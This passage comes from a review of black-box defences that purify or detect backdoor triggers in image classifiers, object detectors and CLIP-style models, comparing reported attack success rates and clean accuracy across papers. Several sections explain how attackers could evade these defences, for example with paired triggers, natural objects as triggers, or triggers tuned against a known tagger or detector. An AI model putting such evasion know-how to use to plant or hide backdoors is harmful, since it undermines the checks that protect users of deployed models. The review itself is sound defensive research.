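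The version with the super-resolution network Real-ESRGAN lowered the average attack success rate over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2%. On GTSRB, the attack success rate was still 20.0%, and 54.4% for a pasted square, while clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 82.6%. A version with a different super-resolution network kept clean accuracy at 90.6%, but its attack success rate was 27.7%.

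The filtering stage matters most for triggers spread smoothly or regularly over the image. A sine-wave trigger still worked on 95.3% of images after resizing alone, 3.2% after filtering alone and 22.6% after both, so in this case resizing made the filtering less effective. Miah and Bi tested their defence on WaNet but not on the strict input-aware attack.

### Restoring a picture from a description of it

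A generative model that fills in missing detail may get it wrong. It could turn a blurred cat into a convincing dog, and the classifier would then give a wrong answer even without a trigger. To prevent this, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) gives the generative model a description of the original picture. Its main new idea is to extract that description before damaging the image.

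The description comes from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), an image tagger separate from the suspect model. For each image, RAM produces a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy", and a set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record visual features in more detail than the tags do.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which a pasted patch makes a backdoored classifier label a church as a dog. RAM's tags for the clean photograph include "clock", "building", "church" and "stone building". With the patch added, the list also contains "daylight" and "lead to", but nothing about a dog. Only the backdoored classifier learned to associate the patch with "dog", so a tagger trained separately would not be expected to make that association.

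SemPurify works in three steps:

1. Run RAM on the suspect image and keep the tags and embeddings.
2. Blur the image to damage any trigger.
3. Generate a restored image with a text-to-image diffusion model, guided by the blurred image, the tags and the embeddings.

The three guides enter the diffusion model separately. An add-on network called ControlNet takes the blurred image and keeps shapes and objects in place. The tags enter as a text prompt would. Extra layers bring in the embeddings, which help with finer features.

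The text-to-image model itself stays fixed, while the parts that feed in the guidance have to be trained. Their training objective is the usual one for a diffusion model with the guides added:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, x⁺, Sₑ, Sₜ)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to a compressed version of the image, zₜ is the noisy result, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The guides are the blurred image x⁺, the embeddings Sₑ and the tags Sₜ. Training lowers the average squared error of the estimate, so the network learns to use the guides where they help recover the image. Yu and colleagues used an existing checkpoint from earlier work on super-resolution instead of training these parts for the backdoor tests, so the purifier's training did not involve the attacks or the test data.

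#### Results for classifiers

Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on five attacks. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after purification, followed by the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 0.90% / 86.18% | 0.39% / 92.77% | 0.99% / 83.18% |
| Pasted square, trained to survive movement | 0.11% / 90.76% | 0.26% / 93.01% | 7.33% / 87.05% |
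| Blended noise | 1.17% / 82.84% | 0.15% / 84.56% | 0.28% / 82.64% |
| Blended cartoon | 2.37% / 83.16% | 5.27% / 80.96% | 6.11% / 77.65% |
| WaNet | 1.41% / 82.08% | 5.68% / 77.50% | 1.21% / 82.34% |
| Average | 1.19% / 85.00% | 2.35% / 85.76% | 3.18% / 82.57% |

On all three datasets, the model classified more triggered images correctly, on average, with this purifier than with any of the five others compared, including ZIP and SampDetox. The attack success rates are also low enough that most remaining errors are ordinary mistakes. The figures may be less precise than they look, because a separate test of the same purifier against WaNet on Imagenette gives 76.91% correct answers instead of 82.34%.

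The loss in clean accuracy varies a lot. Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on Imagenette, but by 7.3 on GTSRB, from 98.08% to 90.81%. When attacks are rare, a loss of 7.3 points means about 73,000 extra mistakes per million inputs. For the GTSRB model with WaNet's backdoor, clean accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

Road signs are probably hard for this method because the 43 classes differ in small details. A tag such as "traffic sign" can help the diffusion model draw a sign, but it doesn't include the number on the original, such as 30 or 80. The embeddings may hold some of that information, and the blurred image holds the rest only if the digits are still legible.

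The paper cites the strict input-aware attack but doesn't test it. WaNet is not a substitute, since it applies the same warp to every image. SemPurify might well stop an input-aware trigger, because restoration changes both the trigger and the image that the trigger has to match. But the blur may not break the trigger, and traces of it could also get through via the guides.

#### What the tags and embeddings contribute

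RAM analyses the suspect image before the blur, so a trigger can affect the guides. Yu and colleagues tested each guide separately on Imagenette. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Guidance | Pasted square | Blended cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 83.21% / 1.07% | 73.42% / 6.96% |
| Tags only | 68.84% / 0.16% | 56.78% / 0.31% |
| Both | 83.18% / 0.99% | 79.36% / 6.11% |

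With tags alone, almost no attacks succeeded, but the model misclassified many more clean images. A list of words can't preserve a faint cartoon or the exact shape of a church. Embeddings preserve more of the picture, and the higher attack success rate suggests that they also preserve more of the trigger. Yu and colleagues describe the two guides as complementary. That fits the results for the blended cartoon, where adding tags to the embeddings raised clean accuracy by about six points. For the pasted square, the tags made almost no difference, and for WaNet they lowered clean accuracy from 82.39% to 76.94%.

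An attacker who knew the method could target the embeddings. The trigger would have to change what RAM records so that the restored image still activates the backdoor. Because RAM is publicly known, the attacker could test triggers on it.

#### CLIP-style encoders and super-resolution

CLIP is a widely used model that places images and text in a shared space, so a photograph of a cat lies near the words "a cat". A user can adapt it to classify images using only a few examples. The attack in this test, BadCLIP, plants a backdoor during that adaptation and uses faint noise as the trigger.

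On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, SemPurify lowered the attack success rate from 98.30% to 0.20%, and the model classified 91.30% of triggered images correctly. Clean accuracy fell only from 92.00% to 91.30%. This was an easy test, since ShrinkPad alone cut the attack success rate to 0.90%. OxfordPets, which requires telling cat and dog breeds apart, is more informative because the attack still succeeded on 47.90% of images after ShrinkPad, compared with 3.20% after SemPurify. The model classified 93.30% of triggered pet images correctly after SemPurify, slightly more than the 92.11% after SampDetox, the best older purifier.

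Yu and colleagues also tested a super-resolution model, EDSR, with a backdoor that makes it output a picture of a black bug. Attack success rates don't apply to a model that produces pictures, so they measured structural similarity. After purification with SemPurify, similarity between the outputs for triggered images and the bug fell from 0.86 to 0.20, and similarity between the outputs for clean images and the correct enlargements fell from 0.89 to 0.78. SemPurify did better on both measures than ZIP, which scored 0.38 and 0.69, but the loss of similarity on clean images matters for a model whose only purpose is to produce accurate detail. The test set, Set14, has only 14 images.

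### Trusting the purifier and paying for it

SemPurify is meant to spare users from having to trust the classifier, but it requires them to trust several other models. Yu and colleagues state that the tagger must be independent of the attack and free of tampering. The text-to-image model and ControlNet must also be clean, since either could add a trigger to an image that had none. Yang and colleagues likewise assume that their diffusion model's training data contained no triggers. Diffusion models can also have backdoors, so a defender who downloads one faces the same problem as with the classifier.

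The risk is smaller if the models come from unrelated sources, because an attacker who tampers with a road-sign classifier would also have to tamper with the purifier and make the two backdoors work together. But RAM uses a pre-trained CLIP encoder to process its tags, so a user who puts SemPurify in front of a CLIP-style model may be relying on closely related models for purification and classification.

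Even clean outside models can restore a trigger that looks like ordinary content, such as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses. A diffusion model has learned that people wear sunglasses, and a tagger could list them by name, so a purifier that works well should put them back. The blended cartoons in Yu and colleagues' tests come closest to this case and were among the hardest triggers to remove, but they were faint overlays, not objects that belonged in the scene.

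Someone with a trusted tagger may not need the suspect model. If the task is to tell churches from dogs, RAM can do it alone. In the super-resolution test, the purifier's restoration network was itself a super-resolution system. Purification makes more sense when the suspect model can do something the trusted ones can't, such as distinguishing 43 kinds of road sign. But SemPurify lost the most clean accuracy on that task.

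"Zero-shot" purifiers may also depend on clean data indirectly. ZIP needs no samples from the defender, but its diffusion model still had to be trained on images. Miah and Bi point out that in their GTSRB comparison, the diffusion models behind ZIP and SampDetox had been trained on GTSRB itself. Miah and Bi's own super-resolution networks had been trained on unrelated images.

Running times differ by several orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues timed several defences on 256 × 256 images using an A100, a powerful graphics processor. ShrinkPad took 0.005 seconds per image, SemPurify 0.51, ZIP 1.04 and SampDetox 12.21. At SemPurify's speed, one processor would need almost six days to process a million images. SemPurify also used about 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.6 for ZIP.

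These times depend heavily on the settings. Yang and colleagues report that SampDetox takes 0.50 seconds per image, or 0.065 seconds with a sampler that skips most diffusion steps, compared with 0.044 seconds with no defence. Miah and Bi measured 6.17 seconds for SampDetox on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 seconds for their own method.

Shi and colleagues suggest two ways to save time. The first is to tile many small images into a large one and purify them together. A 256 × 256 image holds 64 CIFAR-10 images, and tiling made ZIP 33 times faster, but it works only if the images arrive in batches. The second, for images that arrive one at a time, is to run a quick detector such as SCALE-UP first and purify only the images it flags, which made ZIP 39 times faster. This also spares most clean images from damage, but any triggered image the detector misses reaches the model unpurified.

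## Finding and replacing the suspicious region, 2023–2026

A purifier that rebuilds the whole image can damage details that the classifier needs. If the trigger covers a small part of the image, the defender can replace only that part. Februus did this in 2019, but it needed the model's gradients to locate the trigger. Two later defences, BDMAE and TRIM, search for the trigger using queries that return only labels.

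Leaving most of the image untouched can preserve much of the model's accuracy. In tests by Yu and colleagues on German road signs, SemPurify lowered average clean accuracy by 7.3 points and BDMAE by only 0.7.

### How BDMAE searches the image

*Mask and Restore* introduces BDMAE, which uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The network divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and can usually recover the content when 75% of them are missing. It was trained on ordinary photographs, so it probably won't reproduce a masked trigger.

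BDMAE hides a random 75% of the patches, rebuilds them and asks the model for a label. It does this 25 times and then gives each patch two scores. The image score measures how much the rebuilt patch differs from the original, as one minus their structural similarity. The label score is the share of trials in which the patch was missing and the label changed:

s(j) = (1/25) Σₖ mₖ(j) · 1{f(x̃ₖ) ≠ f(x)}

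where mₖ(j) is 1 if trial k hides patch j, and x̃ₖ is the rebuilt image.

Suppose the trigger lies within one patch, and the label changes exactly when that patch is missing. The trigger's patch then scores about 0.75. Any other patch is also missing in about three quarters of the trials where the label changes, so it scores about 0.56. With only 25 trials, random variation can easily hide a gap of this size.

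BDMAE refines each score over ten more rounds. In each round it takes the most suspicious patches, hides half of them and queries the model again. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the hidden half and lowers those of the other half. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse. It tends to hide neighbouring patches together, because most triggers are connected shapes. Finally, it averages the two scores and rebuilds the patches that score highest, up to a quarter of the image. This takes about 47 queries per image, and Yu and colleagues measured a running time of 0.21 seconds.

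The two scores help with different triggers. When the trigger was a single coloured pixel in CIFAR-10 images, the attack still worked 20.0% of the time with the image score alone, but only 0.5% of the time with the label score alone. The label score does worse on larger triggers because random masking often leaves a piece of the trigger visible.

Against small patches on CIFAR-10, BDMAE with the larger autoencoder restored the correct label on 91.1% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%. Input-aware triggers were harder to remove. They still worked 13.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% on GTSRB, compared with 10.5% and 21.4% with the smaller autoencoder. These triggers were irregular coloured shapes, often in several fragments. BDMAE didn't always have to find every fragment. In one picture of a dog, it removed a red line and left a blue one, and the model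 recognised the dog.

### How TRIM tests each region

TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed, searches for outlines of things in the picture instead of squares on a grid. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts.
2. Set aside any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
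3. Inpaint one of the remaining regions, which means filling it in to match its surroundings, and query the model with the result. Repeat this for each region, always starting from the original image.
4. Flag every region whose removal changed the label.
5. Inpaint all the flagged regions together and use the model's label for the final image.

TRIM fills each gap by spreading in the neighbouring colours on small images, and by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on larger ones. It also reuses results from earlier images. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers, and if that list is close enough to the list for a region TRIM has already checked, TRIM applies the earlier result.

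These are Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own results on CIFAR-10. The distributed trigger consists of several pieces in different places.

| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 97.17% → 3.30% | 91.29% → 87.22% | not reported |
| Two triggers | 91.56% → 3.45% | 89.73% → 84.13% | 5.16% |
| Distributed | 88.21% → 2.03% | 86.45% → 84.56% | 2.92% |
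| Input-aware | 98.12% → 16.34% | 90.56% → 86.03% | 5.06% |

About one input-aware trigger in six still worked. An attacker who could try different images would therefore need about six attempts on average.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give two reasons for this. A trigger that changes with every image rarely matches one in TRIM's memory, and it is harder to isolate as a region. The first reason can't explain much, because TRIM fully tests any region that has no match in memory, so a failed match should add time but not reduce accuracy. The second is more convincing, because SAM may not outline a thin, broken curve as one region, and removing a single fragment may not change the label.

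Input-aware triggers can be located, though. The patch stage of *BDFirewall* marks the suspicious area with a network trained on artificial triggers, and this stage alone stopped most of them. The two papers used different backdoored models, but TRIM may have struggled because it relies on outlines of ordinary objects.

### The cost of testing every region

Inpainting one region takes about 5.87 seconds with Stable Diffusion and 0.020 seconds with the simpler method. CIFAR-10 images have about four regions to test, while images from ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, have about 52. At 5.87 seconds each, 52 regions would take about five minutes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report a total inpainting time of about seven seconds per image, which is hard to reconcile with the time for one region. TRIM's memory doesn't fully explain the difference, since after 1,000 images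 it still had to inpaint 28% of the ImageNet-10 regions.

A coarse search can rule out most of the picture before the slow part begins. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, do this in CLIPGuard, a related defence for CLIP. CLIPGuard covers each cell of a grid in turn and measures how far the image's embedding moves:

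Δᵢ = ‖eᵢ − e₀‖

where e₀ is the embedding of the original image and eᵢ is the embedding with cell i covered. It then runs SAM only where the shift is large. It inpaints each region found there and scores it by how far the embedding moves and how much the image's match with its top text labels weakens.

With an 8 × 8 grid, CLIPGuard took 0.95 seconds per image on a subset of ImageNet, compared with 8.04 seconds when it searched the whole picture. The attack success rate was 3.14% with the grid and 5.09% without it, so using the grid did not weaken the defence. A 4 × 4 grid took 0.54 seconds but left the attack success rate at 10.87%.

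Across four older attacks on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CLIPGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 98.41% to 3.22%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 90.04% to 83.95%. It needs a service that returns embeddings, and many services return only a label, although its designers call it fully black-box.

### Regions that matter to the true class

Replacing a region can change the label because the region contains a trigger, or because the model can't recognise the object without it. The two cases are fairly easy to tell apart on a triggered image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show a stop sign with a trigger that makes the model classify it as "turn left". Inpainting the letters S, T, O and P one at a time doesn't change that label, because the trigger is still there, but inpainting the trigger restores the label "stop".

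A clean sign has no trigger to keep the label fixed. If TRIM inpaints the 3 on a 30 sign, the model might classify the sign as 80, and TRIM would then flag the digit.

Such a false alarm usually produces a wrong answer, because TRIM flags a region when removing it changes the label, and then removes that region from the final image. The results fit this explanation. On the model with input-aware triggers, the false positive rate was 5.06% and clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. On the model with two triggers, the figures were 5.16% and 5.6 points. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 attacks, TRIM would stop about 82 input-aware attacks and lose about 45,000 correct answers on clean images.

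TRIM's main protection against this mistake is its size rule. In a separate test on ImageNet-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy loosened the limit on which regions TRIM could purify from 0.15 to 0.5, and clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 38.2%. The rule works when the object fills much of the frame, but a distant road sign might cover far less than a quarter of the image, and TRIM would then test the whole sign as a possible trigger. An attacker could also exploit the rule with a trigger that covers more than a quarter of the image.

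The defence can reuse a wrong verdict from its memory on a similar image. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy lowered the similarity threshold for reuse from 0.95 to 0.80, clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 24.9%.

BDMAE has the same problem on varied photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, its version with the larger autoencoder lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.3% to 69.5%. Accuracy on triggered images was higher, at 73.9%, probably because a trigger draws the search away from the object. On a model with no backdoor, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 69.8%. *Mask and Restore* describes the effect on clean models as minimal, which is true on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by half a point, but not on these ImageNet classes.

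### Triggers that cover for each other

Suppose an attacker puts two yellow squares on a stop sign, and either one alone is enough to make the model label it "speed limit". When TRIM inpaints either square, the other keeps the label unchanged, so TRIM flags nothing and the attack works.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss a weaker trigger when a stronger one controls the label, and they don't treat their 3.45% result as a guarantee. Their illustrated examples also suggest why some pairs of triggers are easy to catch. On one road sign, the first trigger is meant to produce "speed limit 50" and the second "speed limit 80", so removing the one that controls the label should change the label, even if the other then takes over. Two triggers with the same target label would be a harder test, because the label could stay the same when one is removed.

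TRIM makes only one purification pass per image, so it would miss a second trigger that took effect only after the first was removed. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy expect the memory to help with later images, because TRIM can recognise the stronger trigger and concentrate on the remaining regions. But if TRIM has already stored the weaker trigger as harmless, the memory would make it skip that region.

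Testing regions in pairs would expose the two yellow squares. But an image with 52 regions has 1,326 pairs, and the attacker could add a third square.

The distributed trigger in TRIM's tests was easier to stop because its pieces work together, so removing some of them can weaken the whole trigger enough to change the predicted label.

### Triggers with no region to remove

A warp or a faint overlay can cover the whole picture. Replacing one region then removes only part of the trigger, and the rest may be enough to keep the label in place. *Mask and Restore* limits its claims to local triggers for this reason. Yu and colleagues tested BDMAE on both kinds and measured these attack success rates after purification:

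| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 0.66% | 0.30% |
| Blended noise | 30.51% | 17.67% |
| WaNet | 57.27% | 14.64% |
| Blended cartoon | 97.00% | 98.20% |

The figures for noise are lower, but on CIFAR-10 only 30.11% of the images with blended noise got the right label after BDMAE processed them.

BDMAE also had the best scores for preserving image quality in most of these tests, but a defence can score well on this measure by changing almost nothing. Yu and colleagues point out that when BDMAE fails to find the trigger, it changes little, so the purified picture still looks like the input and still contains the trigger. Its structural similarity score on WaNet images was 0.99 out of 1.

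TRIM's main tests don't show how it would handle such triggers, because they used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, even for the blended attack, and didn't include a warp. If SAM did outline an area large enough to contain most of a warp, TRIM would exclude it as too big.

*Mask and Restore* suggests altering the whole image before searching for a region. This might weaken a warp or an overlay, but it would again lose the detail that local repair is meant to preserve.

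### Objects that belong in the scene

A semantic trigger is an ordinary object or feature, such as a piece of clothing, that doesn't look out of place. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* describes VSSC, an automated way to make them. A language model suggests objects that would look natural with the classes in the dataset. An image generator adds one to each picture, and a vision-language model checks that the result looks right. The tests used a red flower or a harness in photographs of dogs, and nuts or a strawberry in photographs of food.

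With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate on dogs ranged from 89.69% to 97.16%, depending on the trigger object and the network. The training images contained only generated objects, but real ones also triggered the backdoor, with a success rate of 59% to 68% in photographs of real scenes at the same poisoning rate. VSSC counts as "sample-specific" because every picture gets a different flower, but it isn't input-aware in the strict sense, since the model has learned to respond to red flowers in general.

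An attacker may not need to edit pictures. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) proposes searching existing image collections for pictures that contain two or more objects, and using one of those objects as the trigger. Such pictures contain no trace of editing for a defender to find.

TRIM lowered VSSC's success rate on ImageNet-10 from 91.61% to 5.13%, a much better result than on input-aware triggers. Clean accuracy fell from 84.17% to 78.73%, and the false positive rate was 6.19%. TRIM tests only whether removing an object changes the label, so the object doesn't need to look suspicious. A flower also has a clear outline and usually covers less than a quarter of the picture, which suits TRIM's search.

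BDMAE would probably be worse at locating these triggers, because its image score relies on the trigger being unrelated to the rest of the picture. The autoencoder might also restore such an object, as might Stable Diffusion in TRIM.

Everyday objects can also set off a backdoor by accident. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports that face recognition models with a bandana as the trigger often reacted to similar accessories. Removing the accessory would help, since a person's identity doesn't depend on it. But if a model has to tell working dogs from pets, a harness may be both the trigger and the best evidence for the right answer. Removing it would stop the attack, but the model could still choose the wrong label.

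## What happens when other people run the tests or the attacker knows the defence

Most of the scores so far come from the people who designed the defence, and they chose the attacks, trigger sizes and settings. Older defences get a second test when somebody proposes a new one and runs them for comparison. The people running this test want the new defence to win, and in the papers on TRIM, BDFirewall, Lite-BD and SemPurify it does win overall. But the comparison shows how an older defence performs under conditions its designers didn't choose. None of these four papers tests any of the other three defences, so the newest scores haven't had even this check.

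### The same defence in different papers

The four papers set up their CIFAR-10 tests differently.

| Tests in the paper on | Poisoning rate | Pasted square | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 10% | 3 × 3 pixels | ResNet-50 |
| BDFirewall | 10% | 3 × 3 pixels | PreActResNet-18 |
| Lite-BD | not given | 6 × 6 pixels | ResNet-18 |
| SemPurify | 5% | 2 × 2 pixels | ResNet-34 |

The next table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after each of three older defences: ShrinkPad, which shrinks and moves the image, and the diffusion purifiers ZIP and SampDetox. ZIP's own figure for the pasted square is an average over three fixed triggers. A dash means there was no test.

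| Trigger | Defence | Own paper | TRIM tests | BDFirewall tests | Lite-BD tests | SemPurify tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | ShrinkPad | 1.6% | 7.4% | – | 49.5% | 2.9% |
| Pasted square | ZIP | 5.9% | 5.6% | 81.1% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Pasted square | SampDetox | 2.1% | – | 14.1% | 98.8% | 1.0% |
| Clean-label patch | ShrinkPad | 3.7% | 9.1% | – | 2.5% | – |
| Clean-label patch | ZIP | – | 88.2% | 93.3% | 100% | – |
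| Blended pattern | ShrinkPad | 1.8% | 7.1% | – | 29.9% | 0.6% |
| Blended pattern | ZIP | 7.8% | 3.6% | 29.3% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Blended pattern | SampDetox | 2.0% | – | 54.3% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| WaNet | ZIP | – | – | 32.2% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| WaNet | SampDetox | 5.6% | – | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | ShrinkPad | – | 47.3% | – | – | – |
| Input-aware | ZIP | – | 31.4% | 14.1% | – | – |
| Input-aware | SampDetox | 1.5% | – | 49.5% | – | – |

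ZIP stopped nearly every attack that used a pasted square in the SemPurify tests, but none in the Lite-BD tests. Trigger size explains part of the difference. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the square from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, the attack success rate after ZIP rose from 5.6% to 39.1%. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models in ZIP and SampDetox may reconstruct a trigger as large as 6 × 6.

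But a 3 × 3 square got past ZIP 5.6% of the time in one paper and 81.1% in another, and size can't explain that difference. The classifiers differed, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, so their square may have covered a much smaller share of the picture. Yu and colleagues copied ZIP's settings and got results close to the published ones, so ZIP's scores seem genuine, but they may hold only for a narrow range of triggers.

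Some findings recur across papers, which makes them more trustworthy than any single score. Clean-label patches survived ZIP in all three papers that tried them. They also survived SampDetox in both re-tests, with attack success rates of 86.5% and 93.8%. A sine wave spread over the image got past ZIP 92.7% of the time in *BDFirewall* and 92.0% in Miah and Bi's tests. SampDetox did stop WaNet's warp in all four papers that tested it.

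BDMAE also worked against the small pasted square in Yu and colleagues' tests, where the model classified 86.2% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly after BDMAE was applied. But when the attacker had trained the backdoor to keep working if the square moved, the attack still succeeded 16.1% of the time.

Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the trigger. In Yu and colleagues' tests, blended noise got past SampDetox 0.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% of the time on Imagenette, which has larger photographs. In *BDFirewall*, input-aware triggers got past ZIP 14.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, 31.7% on CIFAR-100 and 87.1% on Imagenette.

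The purifier's own training data matters too. On German road signs, average clean accuracy with SampDetox was 87.5% in Miah and Bi's tests but 51.9% in Yu and colleagues'. Miah and Bi used a diffusion model trained on those road signs, while Yu and colleagues did not give any defence clean data from the task. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and the lower figure is the better guide for a defender without such data.

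### How hard input-aware triggers are

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a third baseline, FLARE, which they class as a detector. They measured these attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with each older defence running. The "dynamic" trigger varies in appearance or position but isn't input-aware in the strict sense.

| Trigger | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 7.4% | 5.6% | 12.1% |
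| Distributed | 19.6% | 18.2% | 7.2% |
| Two triggers | 38.5% | 19.8% | 11.5% |
| Input-aware | 47.3% | 31.4% | 21.6% |
| Dynamic | 10.3% | 55.1% | 34.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 9.1% | 88.2% | 11.3% |

Input-aware triggers succeeded against each of the three defences more often than distributed triggers or pairs of triggers did. ShrinkPad did worst on them, but ZIP and FLARE did worse on the dynamic trigger, and ZIP also did worse on the clean-label patch. In *BDFirewall*, ZIP stopped input-aware triggers far more often than it stopped a plain pasted square. A purifier's success probably depends more on the trigger's size, shape and contrast than on whether the trigger works on other images.

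The largest disagreement about input-aware triggers is over SampDetox, whose figure is 1.5% in its own paper and 49.5% in *BDFirewall*. The *BDFirewall* tests on CIFAR-10 used the diffusion model that SampDetox's designers had released, so the gap must come from the triggers, the backdoored classifiers, or how each team ran the defence. Neither figure is a safe estimate for a new model until somebody runs both sets of backdoored models side by side.

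### Detectors on a different task

Zhang and colleagues compared TRACE with four black-box detectors built for image classifiers, and all four performed close to chance when used on object detectors. Across six combinations of dataset and object detector, the average AUROC was 0.53 to 0.57 for STRIP, 0.55 to 0.60 for TeCo, 0.46 to 0.48 for SCALE-UP and below 0.6 for FreqDetector, which looks for unnatural traces in an image's frequencies. In the papers that introduced them, TeCo and SCALE-UP had averaged above 0.9 on classifiers.

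This is a harsh test, because nobody designed these methods for pictures with many objects. But Zhang and colleagues' feature table lists SCALE-UP and TeCo as black-box, universal and compatible with object detection. The results show that a method can run on a new task and make no assumption about the attack, yet detect nothing.

### Low attack success rates that prove little

In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's ImageNet-10 tests, the dynamic attack succeeded only 10.46% of the time with no defence. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, so a model unaffected by the trigger would still show an attack success rate of about 10% if the test included pictures of the target class. The attack probably failed to implant a backdoor. With FLARE running, the success rate was higher, at 12.20%.

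Including a failed attack in the average makes weak defences look better. Excluding the failed attack from the five tested on ImageNet-10 raises the average attack success rate with ZIP from 42.6% to 50.7%, but barely changes the rate with TRIM, which goes from 5.1% to 4.8%. Two of the ten road-sign attacks in Miah and Bi's tests were also fairly weak, with success rates of 48% and 68% before any defence.

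A defence can also reduce successful attacks by ruining the classifier. In Miah and Bi's road-sign tests, ShrinkPad had the lowest average attack success rate of any defence, 17.3%, but the model then classified only 8.2% of clean signs correctly. Similarly, FLARE cut the attack success rate of a simulated physical patch on ImageNet-10 to 6.4%, but clean accuracy was only 16.3%.

Papers often don't report how much a defence degrades the performance of a model with no backdoor. Pichler and colleagues made this complaint in 2024, and it still applies. In Yu and colleagues' main table, the row for unattacked models gives their accuracy without a defence, such as 97.99% on road signs, but leaves the cells for all six defences blank. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report false positive rates of 2.9% to 6.2% for TRIM, but they measured them on backdoored models.

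If a user's model has no backdoor, the defence only lowers its accuracy. BDMAE's results on clean models, described earlier, show how much this loss can vary between datasets.

### Settings the defender can't check

Whoever deploys a detector or purifier has to choose its settings before an attack arrives. An AUROC or results at a well-chosen threshold can hide this practical problem.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose TRIM's size limit for regions, a quarter of the image, by measuring how many attacks succeeded at different limits. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 7.5% with a limit of 10% of the image, 2.1% at 20% and 8.5% with no limit. A defender who has never seen a triggered image can't repeat that measurement. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy then kept one limit for every attack, which is fairer than tuning it each time, but they used the same two datasets throughout.

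TRACE can avoid this problem because its score is the difference between two numbers, so a defender with no data can set the threshold at zero. Zhang and colleagues report that TRACE with this threshold still beats Detector Cleanse, the only earlier black-box detector built for this task, even when Detector Cleanse uses its best threshold. But Detector Cleanse is a weak baseline, with an average AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.66 in their tests.

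It also isn't always clear which defences need clean data. Yu and colleagues rule out BDFirewall for strict black-box use because, they say, it needs clean images to set detection thresholds. *BDFirewall* instead describes using clean images to train the networks that find and remove triggers. Either way, a defender with no clean images would have trouble using it.

### Attackers who know the defence

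All the re-tests above use attacks designed without the defence in mind. Pichler and colleagues argue that a fair test should let the attacker adapt to the defence and not the other way round, because a defence that works only while it stays secret offers little security. Such tests are rare. In the ones described earlier, adaptive attackers beat ShrinkPad, STRIP and ZIP, though the trigger that beat ZIP worked much less often on a system without ZIP.

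Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against an attacker who knows everything about it and can accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to detect. They varied how much weight the attacker gave to avoiding detection. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then TRACE's AUROC.

| What the attack does | Least weight on escaping | Most weight on escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false object appear | 97.5% / 0.942 | 73.3% / 0.620 |
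| Makes an object vanish | 89.3% / 0.851 | 58.3% / 0.594 |
| Changes an object's class | 94.7% / 0.929 | 68.1% / 0.614 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that TRACE is robust because evading it lowers the attacks' success rate by 24 to 31 percentage points. But the attacks still succeeded more than half the time, and TRACE did only slightly better than guessing. If the scores of clean and triggered pictures followed normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.62 would mean catching about 11% of triggered pictures at a 5% false positive rate. An attacker who can try several pictures would probably accept the lower success rate in exchange for being detected less often.

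When making objects vanish, the attacker did better on both measures with less weight on escaping than at the highest setting. With that lower weight, the attack succeeded 75.2% of the time and the AUROC was 0.576. Attackers would search for such settings, so testing only a handful of values chosen by the defence's designers may understate the danger.

The papers on TRIM, BDFirewall, Lite-BD and SemPurify report no comparable test in their main text, so their low attack success rates were measured against attackers who weren't trying to beat these defences. The BDFirewall paper comes closest, because it tests triggers chosen to break the defence's main assumption that a trigger looks different from the rest of the picture. The defence coped with a physical patch and artificial reflections, but failed against a backdoor that any green car activates.

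*BDFirewall* plays down this failure because the attack works only on a particular group of images, while most attacks can put a trigger on any image. But an attacker who knew that the target system used BDFirewall, and who only needed it to misclassify cars, would have a good reason to choose this attack.

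## Runtime defence for language models, 2021–2026

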